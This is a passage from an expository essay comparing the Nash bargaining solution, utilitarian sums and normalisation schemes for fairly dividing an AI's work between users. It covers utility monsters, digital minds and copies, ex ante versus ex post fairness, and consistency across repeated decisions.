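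Garrabrant points out that a rule that protects the worst-off person has a monster of its own, which he calls Oscar the Grouch. Oscar hates everything, and even his favourite world gives him only "one bazillionth" of a unit of utility. If other people can easily get more than that, a rule that maximises the smallest utility spends almost everything on Oscar. In the problem with Ana and Ben, if each hour Ben gets counts as only 0.01, the equal-gains rule gives him 99 of the 100 hours.

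Changing the units of Ben's utilities can make him either kind of monster. If we write them as large numbers, he gets most of the hours when we maximize the sum, and if we write them as small numbers, he gets most of the hours when we maximize the minimum. The Nash solution gives him 50 hours in both cases, and in a group of n people like him and Ana it gives him 1/n of the hours.

### A louder report or a greater need

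Whether the even split is a good answer depends on what the 3 means. Perhaps Ana and Ben each rated how much an hour is worth to them, and Ben uses bigger numbers than Ana or has learned that bigger numbers get him more help. Or an hour might really do more for him, because the AI spends it adjusting the treatment for his severe pain, while an hour for Ana saves her some typing.

The Nash solution splits the week evenly whether or not Ben is exaggerating. This protects Ana if he is, but if his pain is real, he stays in pain for longer so that Ana can type less.

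The sum has the opposite problem, because it gives the week to Ben whether he is in pain or only reports his preferences in stronger terms. It also doesn't distinguish a need from a strong taste. The survey questions in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* separate the two. Respondents divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith as justly as possible, and the two men differ in at most one respect. Smith might need more grapefruit than Jones, believe that grapefruit are less nutritious than Jones thinks, or have different tastes. Roemer's complaint applies here, since the utility numbers can be the same in all three cases. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) used ethical judgements to evaluate utilitarianism, maximin and several bargaining rules, and also studied how far needs, tastes and beliefs can each account for an unequal division.

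The Nash solution also gives a lot to people who have very little at stake. If Ben's hour counts as 0.001 because he would hardly notice the help, he still gets 50 hours. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case, a digital mind whose preference could be as simple as having a particular red button pressed at least once. If the AI has time either to press the button or to treat Ben's pain, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss, as it was for the medical treatment and the restaurant booking. The mind wants nothing else, so its preferences don't show that its stake is small, even though the button seems trivial to us.

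Protection against exaggerated scale also doesn't stop people from gaining by lying about their attitude to risk. The cautious Ben, whose utility is the square root of his hours, gets 33.3 hours if he is honest and 50 if he pretends to care only about his expected hours. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reports earlier results showing that, when everyone's ranking of outcomes is public, each person does best under the Nash solution by claiming to be as little averse to risk as that ranking allows, whatever the others claim. If they are dividing a single good, these lies lead to an equal division. That is harmless if Ana and Ben have equal claims, but it doesn't help the AI find out who needs more.

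### Setting everyone's range to one

A utilitarian can reply that utility monsters come from carelessly chosen units, and that we should fix the units by a fair formal rule before adding utilities. The simplest rule is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that normalising this way and then adding is the only procedure that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main condition they weakened requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. They weakened it so that the strength of people's preferences can also count.

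Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. If Ana finds plan X as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome (and otherwise her worst), and plan Y as good as a 40% chance, she prefers X with a strength of 0.3. The added condition is that if Ana and Ben have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options, and nobody else has a preference, the group must be indifferent. Everyone must then have the same weight.

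With range normalisation, an hour in the original problem is worth 0.01 to both Ana and Ben, so Ben's hour no longer counts as 3. This removes the utility monster, but the rule is again indifferent between all divisions of the week, as it was when Ben's hour counted as 1.

A small change can also break the tie. If Ana can use only 99 hours, each hour is worth 1/99 to her and 1/100 to Ben, so the rule gives her 99 hours and him one. The Nash solution still gives them 50 each. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a similar example with three alternatives. The group strictly prefers the middle one however small a certain difference in people's utilities is, but becomes completely indifferent when that difference is zero.

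A jump like this rewards lying. Ana could claim that 99 hours would satisfy her completely, even if she could use all 100, and give up one hour to win nearly the whole week. According to the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that satisfies the Pareto condition is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator. The Nash solution also counts there as a normalisation, a "collective" one, because each person's scale (their equalising weight) depends on everybody's utilities.

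The Nash solution and relative utilitarianism (the range-normalised sum) both belong to a class of two-person rules that Miyagawa (2002) describes in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*. These rules rescale each person's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at their best outcome, then maximise some function of the results. The Nash solution maximises the product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximises the minimum, and relative utilitarianism maximises the sum. Of these three, only the Nash solution would choose the same policy without the rescaling. When Ana can use only 60 hours, relative utilitarianism gives her all 60.

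The main objection to range normalisation is that it doesn't recognise needs. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They defend this as an ethical principle, following Robbins. But if Ben is in severe pain, relieving it completely counts for no more than finishing all of Ana's typing or pressing the red button.

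The normalisation also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the AI could delete Ben's files, which would be as bad for him as 100 hours of help would be good. His range is now twice as wide, so an hour is worth 0.005 to him but still 0.01 to Ana, and the rule gives her the whole week. Measuring from the disagreement point, as in Miyagawa's version, avoids this problem because deleting the files would leave Ben below that point. A new best outcome for Ben could still lower the normalised value of his hours.

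### Equalising the variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that range normalisation ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. They mostly discuss people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but they treat comparing theories and comparing people as the same formal problem. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes a single lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she must not lie, even if she gives the second theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

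The same thing can happen with people. Suppose the AI has a hundred possible policies. Ben finds fifty of them fine (1) and the other fifty unacceptable (0). Ana finds one wonderful (1), one disastrous (0), and the other 98 close to 0.5. In nearly every choice where they disagree, Ben's preference far outweighs Ana's.

Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically are from their average. Ben's standard deviation is 0.5 and Ana's is about 0.07. Dividing by these makes the gap between best and worst 2 for Ben and about 14 for Ana. Her rare extremes now count about seven times as much as his, and her small everyday preferences also count about seven times as much as before, relative to his.

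Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want to give everyone an "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no say, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a person's say by how far that person's utilities are from complete indifference. They treat a list of utilities as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. The straight-line distance from this point to the nearest indifferent one is proportional to the standard deviation of the utilities, so equalising it leads to variance normalisation. Measuring distance by the largest difference on any single option instead leads to range normalisation. They also consider how much a tiny amount of extra weight for one party would improve the group's decisions by that party's own standards, and equalising this leads to variance normalisation too. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because the most natural version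 of each argument supports it.

A problem with normalizing by variance is that the result depends on which options are listed and how probable each one is. Suppose plan A is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, plan B is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and the two are equally probable. The plans tie. Now add an equally probable plan C, worth 0.5 to Ana and 0 to Ben. There is no reason to choose C, since it is worse than A for Ana and no better for Ben. But adding it reduces Ana's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.41 and Ben's from 0.5 to 0.47. After each person's values are divided by their standard deviation, a unit counts for more when it goes to Ana, so A beats B.

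To settle the list, the three philosophers propose using the probabilities that a decision-maker would assign to the options before having any evidence. They accept that this would be hard to apply, but say they are proposing a standard for the right decision and that how to reach it is a separate question. An AI has to reach a decision, so its designers would need some approximation, and their choice of approximation could favour Ana or Ben.

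Normalising separately within each decision would be easier, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of this kind can lead to cycles. With only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has the same normalised gap between them, so the rule amounts to a majority vote. If Ana ranks the plans A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A and a third person, Cleo, ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Normalising within each decision also means that the method can't count a decision as mattering more to one person than to another. In a decision about a wheelchair ramp, a colleague who dislikes how it looks would count as much as one who needs it to get into the building.

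Shulman and Bostrom criticise giving preferences an equal say. This could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, and it leaves out the emotions by which we usually judge how much someone wants something. It also gives powerful agents with good alternatives no more weight than agents with none, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate. The Nash solution handles this last problem better because it measures gains from the disagreement point, but it shares the first two. Shulman and Bostrom also think that weights based on bargaining power come "perilously close" to might makes right, and that such weights offer no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whether or not the vulnerable have any power.

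### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom think that future AI systems could make Nozick's utility monsters real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. It might feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. It might also need much less energy to stay alive. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

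If digital minds have well-being, most of these gains would be real benefits rather than exaggerated reports. Super-beneficiaries are therefore like Ben in pain, on a much larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. If one super-beneficiary and one human each gain in proportion to their resources, the Nash solution would instead give them half each, although this would lose nearly half of the achievable total welfare.

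When humans have diminishing returns to resources, a compromise can give both humans and digital minds much more than half of their best possible gain. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving humans everything, nothing, or 0.01% of all resources, with the rest going to digital minds. For a total utilitarian, the 0.01% policy is about 99.99% as good as giving humans nothing. For ordinary humans, it may be over 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The Nash product favours compromises like this. If we treat humans and digital minds as two parties who both get nothing without a deal, and measure each side's gain as a fraction of its best possible gain, the 0.01% policy has a product of at least 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 0.9. The Nash solution's product is at least as high, and neither fraction can be more than 1, so each side gets at least about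 90% of its best possible gain. Maximising the utilitarian sum still gives humans nothing, even though this raises the total by only about 0.01%.

### Copies

This guarantee depends on counting all the digital minds as one party. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes that paper for conflating a single being whose interests outweigh a human's with a large number of beings whose interests do so collectively. The Nash solution treats these cases very differently. A single being gets no extra hours for gaining more from each hour, but it can get more by making copies of itself.

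Suppose Ben makes nine copies of himself, and all ten Bens benefit from the same work. The Nash product now includes Ben's gain ten times, so Ana's share falls from 50 hours to about 9. A weighted Nash solution in which Ben's weight is ten times Ana's gives the same result. Kalai (1977) studied this connection between copied bargainers and unequal weights in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. Maximising the sum of gains is even more sensitive to copying. If an hour is worth the same to everyone, a single copy of Ben breaks the tie and gives him the whole week. A rule that maximises the smallest gain is unaffected, because the copies gain whenever Ben does. But if the copies want separate work done, that rule divides the hours eleven ways, and Ana gets about 9.

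The Nash solution offers humans little protection if there are enough copies of digital minds. If there are a million digital minds for every human, each bargains separately, and their gains are proportional to their resources, humans get at most about a millionth of everything. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds could multiply quickly and had an equal claim to it, the payment would soon be too small for a human to live on.

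One remedy is to count a person and their copies as one party. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would change our constitutions to stop people from winning elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making each person share their voting power with their copies. If each of the ten Bens has a tenth of a vote, the Nash solution again gives Ana 50 hours.

But the copies may be conscious and have lives of their own, and a shared vote would give each a tenth of Ana's say because of how he came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. A designer who accepts it can make copies share a vote only if she would impose the same rule on humans who could copy themselves.

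## Should fairness be judged before or after chance has played out?

When an AI has time either to treat Ben's pain or to press a digital mind's button, but not both, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. Both have the same prospects before the toss, but afterwards one has everything they wanted and the other has nothing. Anyone who wants a fair rule has to decide whether to judge fairness by the prospects, which economists call an *ex ante* judgement, or by the final outcomes, which they call an *ex post* judgement.

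Judging fairness before rather than after chance has played out can reverse the ranking of options under a product of utilities, but it makes no difference under a weighted sum, because the expected weighted sum always equals the weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

### One task and two people

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 with the example of a government that has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to one of them outright or toss a coin. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) explains that Harsanyi's conditions make the two policies equally good, although many people would prefer the toss because it gives both a fair chance.

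Suppose an AI has time for one task, either Ana's or Ben's. A finished task is worth 1 to the person who asked for it and nothing to the other, and both get zero if there is no deal. With equal weights, the utilitarian sum is 1 whether the AI does Ana's task or tosses a coin. The Nash solution multiplies expected gains, so doing Ana's task scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the toss scores ½ × ½ = 0.25. If we instead multiply the gains after the toss and average the results, the toss also scores 0, because one of the two always ends up with nothing.

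The system could also use an untested method that has an even chance of finishing both tasks and otherwise finishes neither. This gives Ana and Ben each the same chance of success as the toss.

| Policy | Sum of expected gains | Product of expected gains | Expected product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's task for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the tasks | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both tasks or neither, even chance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

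The product of expected gains depends only on each person's own chances, so it is the same for the toss and the untested method. For two people, it equals the square of their average expected gain minus the square of half the difference between their expected gains. For a given average, the product is therefore lower when their expected gains are unequal, but it is unaffected by inequality that arises only once chance has played out.

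The expected product also depends on whether people win and lose together, because it equals the product of their expected gains plus the covariance of those gains. The covariance is −0.25 for the toss, where one person gains as the other loses, and +0.25 for the untested method, where their gains rise and fall together.

Tripling all of Ben's utilities triples every score in both columns and leaves the rankings unchanged, so scale invariance doesn't help us choose between the two versions. Nash's own version applies before chance has played out, because his feasible set records only expected utilities. In that set, the toss and the untested method are the same point, (½, ½).

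### What each version gives up

Preferring the toss violates the independence axiom, which is why Harsanyi's theorem does not cover the Nash product. By symmetry, doing Ana's task is as good as doing Ben's. If each option is replaced by a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of doing Ben's task, the first becomes the toss and the second is still doing Ben's task. Independence therefore requires the toss to be no better than doing Ben's task.

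The expected product satisfies independence but breaks the Pareto condition. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben can either toss a coin for all 100 hours or take 40 hours each. Both prefer the toss, which has the higher product of expected gains (2,500 against 1,600). But the toss has an expected product of zero, because one of them always gets nothing, so an AI that maximised the expected product would give them 40 hours each.

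Gustafsson and Kowalczyk sort Harsanyi's critics in much the same way. Some deny independence, as Diamond did, while others accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but deny it for uncertain prospects.

Dropping independence still leaves strong constraints. Epstein and Segal replace it with two conditions. If the group is indifferent between two options, a lottery that gives one of them a 1/3 chance and the other a 2/3 chance must be as good as the lottery with those chances reversed. And if some members prefer one option and some prefer the other, an even toss between them must be better than either. Together with continuity and the Pareto condition, these imply that the group ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, one family of such functions is

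A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are expected gains and A is at least 0 and less than 1. When A is 0, this is twice the Nash product. As A approaches 1, it approaches the square of the sum, which ranks policies as the utilitarian rule does. In Diamond's case, the toss scores ½ + A/2 and the certain choice scores A, so the toss wins for every value in the family. Only at A = 0 can we change Ben's units without changing the ranking.

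This supports the Nash product only for two people. With three, the product is no longer quadratic and fails Epstein and Segal's symmetry condition. Suppose one plan gives three people gains of 1, 1 and 8, and another gives them 2 each, so the product is 8 for both plans. The product of expected gains is 11.1 for a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the equal plan and a 1/3 chance of the unequal one, but 10.7 if those chances are swapped.

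### Is the toss worth anything?

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975, arguing that if independence applies to individuals, it applies to groups too. He said that anyone who found the weighted sum too indifferent to equality should give up the Pareto condition rather than independence, and admit to sometimes putting equality ahead of people's good.

He also argued that even if lotteries had some value, tossing coins would be superfluous because chance has already distributed people's talents and circumstances. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". One of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to reassign everyone's genes at random, which few people would think morally better than leaving genes as they are.

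Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but think the example doesn't count against Diamond. Before birth, when people have names but no genes, a fair lottery over genes may well be valuable. That lottery has already taken place in nature, and a second one may add nothing or even make things worse. They think some randomness is valuable, whether it comes from nature or from an official. This requires the group's ranking to take past lotteries into account, which raises the question of why the AI should not toss again once Ana has won.

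A utilitarian can also accept some reasons for a lottery. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else guards against "partiality and oppression". A lottery is useful for the same reason if an AI might have a hidden bias towards some of its users. This argument is about better outcomes, so accepting it doesn't require giving up independence.

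Another reply to Diamond keeps independence by describing the outcomes more fully. If it matters that Ben had a fair chance, losing a fair toss is a different outcome for him from never having been considered. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that the philosopher John Broome defended this approach in 1984. Suppose a fair chance is worth 0.1 to whoever loses. The toss then has a total of 1.1, compared with 1 for doing Ana's task, so the utilitarian rule chooses the toss without breaking any axiom.

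This works formally, but someone has to decide that the fair chance is worth 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.5. If Ben doesn't care how he lost, the 0.1 can't come from his own preferences. The fuller description also weakens the case for the weighted sum, because if any feature of a procedure can count as part of the outcome, almost no pattern of choices violates the independence axiom. Some proofs of Harsanyi's theorem also assume that outcomes can be combined freely into lotteries, but "Ben loses a fair toss" can't be an outcome of a lottery that has no toss.

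### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant argues that groups have a good reason to break independence. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be by far the best outcome for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They agree to take the job if the offer comes and to move to Atlanta if it doesn't. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's ranking of Atlanta and Boston.

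The Nash product can produce this pattern. Suppose Alice gains 3 from Atlanta, 2 from Boston and 2 from California, while Bob gains 1, 3 and 10. Without California, the product is 3 for Atlanta and 6 for Boston. With an 80% chance of California, planning on Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice an expected gain of 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 18.0. Planning on Boston gives them 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. The product is now higher for Atlanta because Bob already expects so much from California that switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta lowers his expected gain by less than 5%, while it raises Alice's by 10%. The sum of their gains is higher for Boston in both situations, at 5 to 4 without California and 10.6 to 10.4 with an 80% chance of it.

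Critics reply that if Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, both might do better than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts this but assumes that no efficient compensation is available, which is plausible for a couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. For an AI that makes many small decisions for the same people, compensation is often easy, so the case for breaking independence is weaker.

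### When the result is certain to be unequal

Fleurbaey thinks that considering only people's prospects can hide a loss we know is coming. Suppose climate change will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. But each person might gain or lose, so nobody's expected utility falls, and a ranking based only on individual expectations treats the change as harmless.

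The Nash product has the same problem in the choice between the toss for 100 hours and the split of 40 hours each. Judged as certain outcomes, the split scores 1,600 and either result of the toss scores 0, yet the toss is still the Nash choice. This violates the principle Fleurbaey calls *dominance*, that one policy is better than another if its result is better however chance turns out. He supports it by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's values but knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend the split in either case, so we know the advice without asking.

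The obvious defense of the toss is that Ana and Ben both want it. Fleurbaey answers that they want it only because they don't know how the coin will land, and if they knew, one of them would want the split. An impartial decision-maker already knows that one of them will end up with nothing, just not which one. This argument is strongest when losing would be a disaster. It is harder to see why the AI should overrule Ana and Ben when they understand the odds and can both live with losing.

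Anyone persuaded by this argument still has to choose among several ex post versions of the Nash product. The product of gains, the sum of their logarithms and their geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product) all rank certain outcomes in the same way. Their expected values can rank gambles differently, and maximising the expected product can mean choosing a gamble that everyone likes less than a certain alternative. Suppose an AI can give each of two people 6 units for certain, or an even chance of 10 each and otherwise nothing. Both prefer the certain 6, but the expected product is 36 for the certain option and 50 for the gamble. With ten people, an AI that maximised the expected product would choose a 1% chance of 10 each over a certain 6 each. Maximising the expected sum of logarithms leads to too much caution. It favours a certain 4 each over an even chance of 10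 each or 1 each, although everyone would expect 5.5 from the gamble.

The expected geometric mean avoids both mistakes, because when everyone gets the same amount, the geometric mean is that amount. It belongs to a class that Fleurbaey calls the *expected equally distributed equivalent*. Such a rule scores each possible outcome by the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these scores, weighted by probability. Fleurbaey proves that any ranking must take this form if it satisfies dominance and agrees with people's unanimous preferences in two cases, when there is no risk and when everyone ends up equal whatever happens.

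These rules can block a gamble that affects only the person taking it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 2 units, and Ana could swap hers for an even chance of 4.1 or 0.1. She prefers the gamble because its expected value is 2.1, and it doesn't affect Ben. But the expected geometric mean falls from 2 to about 1.7, so the AI would not let her take it. The Nash solution would allow it, because the product of expected gains rises from 4 to 4.2.

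Fleurbaey shows that every rule with some aversion to inequality faces this difficulty. Suppose the AI can also choose a shared gamble on the same coin, which gives both people 2.9 units on heads and 0.9 on tails. Each expects 1.9 units from it, so both prefer the certain 2. If the AI respects Ana's preference for her private gamble, it must rank that gamble above the certain 2 units, and therefore above the shared gamble. But on heads the shared gamble gives them 2.9 each instead of 4.1 and 2, and on tails it gives them 0.9 each instead of 0.1 and 2. The product is higher for the shared gamble whichever way the coin lands, so by dominance the AI must rank the shared gamble above Ana's private one.

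If we insist on dominance and on respecting a subgroup's preferences about risks that its members share equally and that affect nobody else, the only rule left is a weighted sum. Fleurbaey thus reaches Harsanyi's conclusion without assuming independence and with a much weaker Pareto condition. This is a better argument for the sum than Harsanyi's theorem. Because the members of the subgroup all win or all lose together, a critic can't reject the argument by saying that their preferences about the risk were uninformed.

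### Wanting both kinds of fairness

Many people would rank the untested method for Ana's and Ben's tasks first, the coin toss second and the certain choice last. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows why this ranking is difficult to model. The paper examines five leading economic models of how individuals value fairness, all of which describe preferences only over outcomes that are certain. The models can be extended to lotteries in two obvious ways. Averaging a model's score over the possible outcomes, as the expected product does, satisfies independence but leaves no room for ex ante fairness. Replacing uncertain amounts with their expected values, as the Nash solution does, allows ex ante fairness but rules out ex post fairness.

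They also prove a more general conflict. Suppose the AI ranks the untested method above the coin toss, and one coin decides the results of both. Under the untested method, Ana and Ben both win on heads. Under the toss, Ben wins on heads and Ana on tails. Ben's results are the same in both, so the AI must think it better for Ana to win on heads than on tails when Ben wins on heads. If its ranking of Ana's lotteries doesn't depend on what Ben gets, it must think the same when Ben wins on tails. But Ana winning on heads and Ben on tails is the coin toss with the sides swapped, and both winning on tails is the untested method with the sides swapped. So the AI would have to rank the toss both above and below the untested method.

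An AI that prefers people to share the same fate therefore has to consider what happens to Ben when it ranks Ana's gambles, and can't rely only on her attitude to risk.

Fudenberg and Levine note that a mixture of the two extensions can reflect both kinds of fairness. With the Nash product, an equal mixture scores 0 for the certain choice, 0.125 for the toss and 0.375 for the untested method, which is the intuitive order. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both approaches. In the choice between the toss for 100 hours and the split of 40 hours each, the mixture scores 1,250 for the toss and 1,600 for the split, so the AI would choose the policy that both people like less. The mixture also breaks independence, because it ranks a toss to decide between the two tasks above doing either task for certain.

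## Do the two rules stay consistent over many decisions?

An AI that serves the same people for months can apply its rule to each decision separately, or once to a policy covering all of them. If everyone agrees about the probabilities, a weighted sum leads to the same choices either way. The Nash solution can lead to different choices, and applying it to each decision separately can leave everyone worse off.

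### Two days of work

Suppose an AI works for Ana and Ben on two days. On day one it can give Ana a utility of 9 and Ben 1, or give them 4 each. On day two it can give Ana 1 and Ben 9, or give them 4 each. Without a deal they get nothing on either day, and each person's total utility is the sum over the two days.

| Method | Day one (Ana, Ben) | Day two (Ana, Ben) | Total (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
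| Nash, each day separately | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 |
| Nash, each day separately, with lotteries | 5.3, 3.2 | 3.2, 5.3 | 8.5, 8.5 |
| Nash, once for the whole policy | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 10, 10 |
| Equal-weight sum, either way | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 10, 10 |

On day one, the product of the two people's gains is 9 for the lopsided plan and 16 for the equal one, so the Nash solution takes the equal plan. If the AI can randomise, the best lottery gives the lopsided plan a 4/15 chance, which raises the product slightly. Over both days, the product is 100 for the two lopsided plans and 64 for the two equal ones, so the Nash solution takes the lopsided plans.

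The daily bargains go wrong because they trade Ana's units against Ben's at a different rate each day. With lotteries, the equalising weights count one of Ben's units as 1.67 of Ana's on day one, and one of Ana's as 1.67 of Ben's on day two. So on day one Ben keeps units that would have been worth more to Ana, and on day two Ana keeps units that would have been worth more to Ben. Both would gain if each gave way on the day when they would lose less by it.

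A sum with fixed weights cannot make this mistake. If Ana gets a₁ and a₂ on the two days and Ben gets b₁ and b₂, the total is

w₁(a₁ + a₂) + w₂(b₁ + b₂) = (w₁a₁ + w₂b₁) + (w₁a₂ + w₂b₂).

Each bracket on the right concerns a single day, so maximizing each one maximizes the total, whatever the weights. If Ana's weight is three times Ben's, the AI picks the lopsided plan on day one and the equal plan on day two, whether it considers the days separately or together. The totals are 13 for Ana and 5 for Ben.

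The weights do have to stay the same from day to day. Suppose the AI rescales gains every morning so that each person's best gain is 1, then adds them. On day one the lopsided plan scores 1 + 0.25 and the equal plan scores 0.44 + 1, so the AI chooses the equal plan. Each person ends up with 8, the same as under the daily Nash solution.

If the choice on day one changes what is possible on day two, perhaps because it uses up a budget, the AI has to plan ahead under either rule. On day two, an AI with fixed weights can ignore what people have already received, because that only adds a constant to every option's total. An AI that uses the Nash product has to take it into account. Suppose the AI followed the lopsided plan on day one, so Ana has 9 and Ben has 1. If it treats day two as a new problem, it gives them 4 each, and Ben finishes with 5 to Ana's 13. If it counts what they already have,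 it keeps to the plan, because 10 × 10 is greater than 13 × 5.

### Planning before a coin lands

Memory is enough to keep the AI to its two-day plan because nothing in the plan is uncertain. Suppose instead that there is only one day, and a fair coin decides whether the AI faces the options of day one or those of day two. If the AI applies the Nash solution after the toss, Ana and Ben can each expect about 4.3. If it plans before the toss to take the lopsided option either way, they can each expect 5.

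Both people prefer planning here, but that isn't always so. Suppose the AI has 100 hours to divide and an hour is worth 1 to each person. If a coin lands heads, Ben can use at most 10 of the hours, and if it lands tails, he can use them all. If the AI waits for the coin to land, the Nash solution gives Ana 90 hours and Ben 10 on heads, and 50 each on tails, so Ana expects 70 hours and Ben 30. If the AI plans in advance, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 expected hours, for example by giving Ben 10 hours on heads and 90 on tails. Ana therefore expects 20 fewer hours when the AI plans than when it waits.

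Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about rules that choose a point from any convex feasible set. The first assumes a linearity condition, which amounts to requiring that people have the same expected utilities whether the rule chooses before or after the uncertainty resolves. Any rule that satisfies both this condition and the Pareto condition must be utilitarian for some set of weights.

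The argument for this is close to the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a coin decides which of two problems the AI will face. The best plan made in advance lies on the edge of a convex set, so it maximizes a weighted total of utilities for some weights. That total is the average of the totals on heads and on tails, so the choice in each case must have the largest total under those weights. Otherwise the AI could raise the average by replacing that choice. So if the AI makes the same choices whether it plans in advance or waits for the coin to land, one set of weights must explain its choices in both problems. The same argument works for any number of problems at once.

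The weights don't have to be equal. If several policies tie under those weights, the AI also needs a tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on when it chooses.

Myerson's second theorem uses a weaker condition, which he calls concavity. Planning may differ from waiting, but it must never leave anyone worse off. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition along with the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The equal-gains rule satisfies concavity because the AI can always plan to do what it would have done after waiting. Under this rule, waiting gives both people the same gain on heads and the same gain on tails, so their expected gains are also equal, and the best equal-gains plan is at least as good for both. In the case where Ben may be able to use only 10 hours, the rule gives each person 30 expected hours with waiting and 50 with planning.

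The Nash solution satisfies the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it must violate the concavity condition in some cases, including the one where Ana loses her 20 hours. As a result, Ana and Ben will argue about when to bargain, because she will want to wait until the coin has landed and he will want to settle today. Under a weighted sum, neither gains anything by changing the date.

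### Machina's parent

Anyone who follows Diamond in preferring a coin toss to handing a single good to one person has to explain why they shouldn't toss again once they know the winner. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a mother with one sweet and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the sweet to either child, so she tosses, and Abigail wins. She can now give Abigail the sweet or toss again, which looks like the choice she faced before the first toss. If she always acts on her preference for tossing, she will toss forever and neither child will get the sweet.

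The argument for tossing again assumes that only the future matters when she chooses. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, a narrower idea than the moral theory of the same name. *Who Are I* (2021), a study of people whose preferences change over time, credits Machina with noticing that it is a hidden assumption in many discussions of inconsistency. Under this assumption, a person halfway through a series of decisions evaluates what remains with the same preferences they had at the start, as if the series were just beginning. Machina described another kind of person, who adjusts their preferences along the way and so still wants to carry out the original plan. According to *Who Are I*, few studies have examined how people update their preferences, so the assumption lacks broad empirical support.

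Machina defended the mother who keeps to her plan, because the risk that Benjamin ran still counts after it has gone against him. He had a 50% chance of getting the sweet, and his mother can treat that as a reason to let the result stand. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, formalise the example with a game in which someone may accept an offer of nothing because they had an equal chance of getting everything. They conclude that a person who cares whether a process is fair, as well as whether its result is, has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

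*Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency* (Bradley and Stefansson, 2025) adds the reply that a second toss would make the chances unequal. If the mother will toss again whenever Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ and Abigail's is only ¼, so the second toss would undo the fairness that the first was meant to provide. The paper also mentions the simpler view that Abigail owns the sweet once she has won it.

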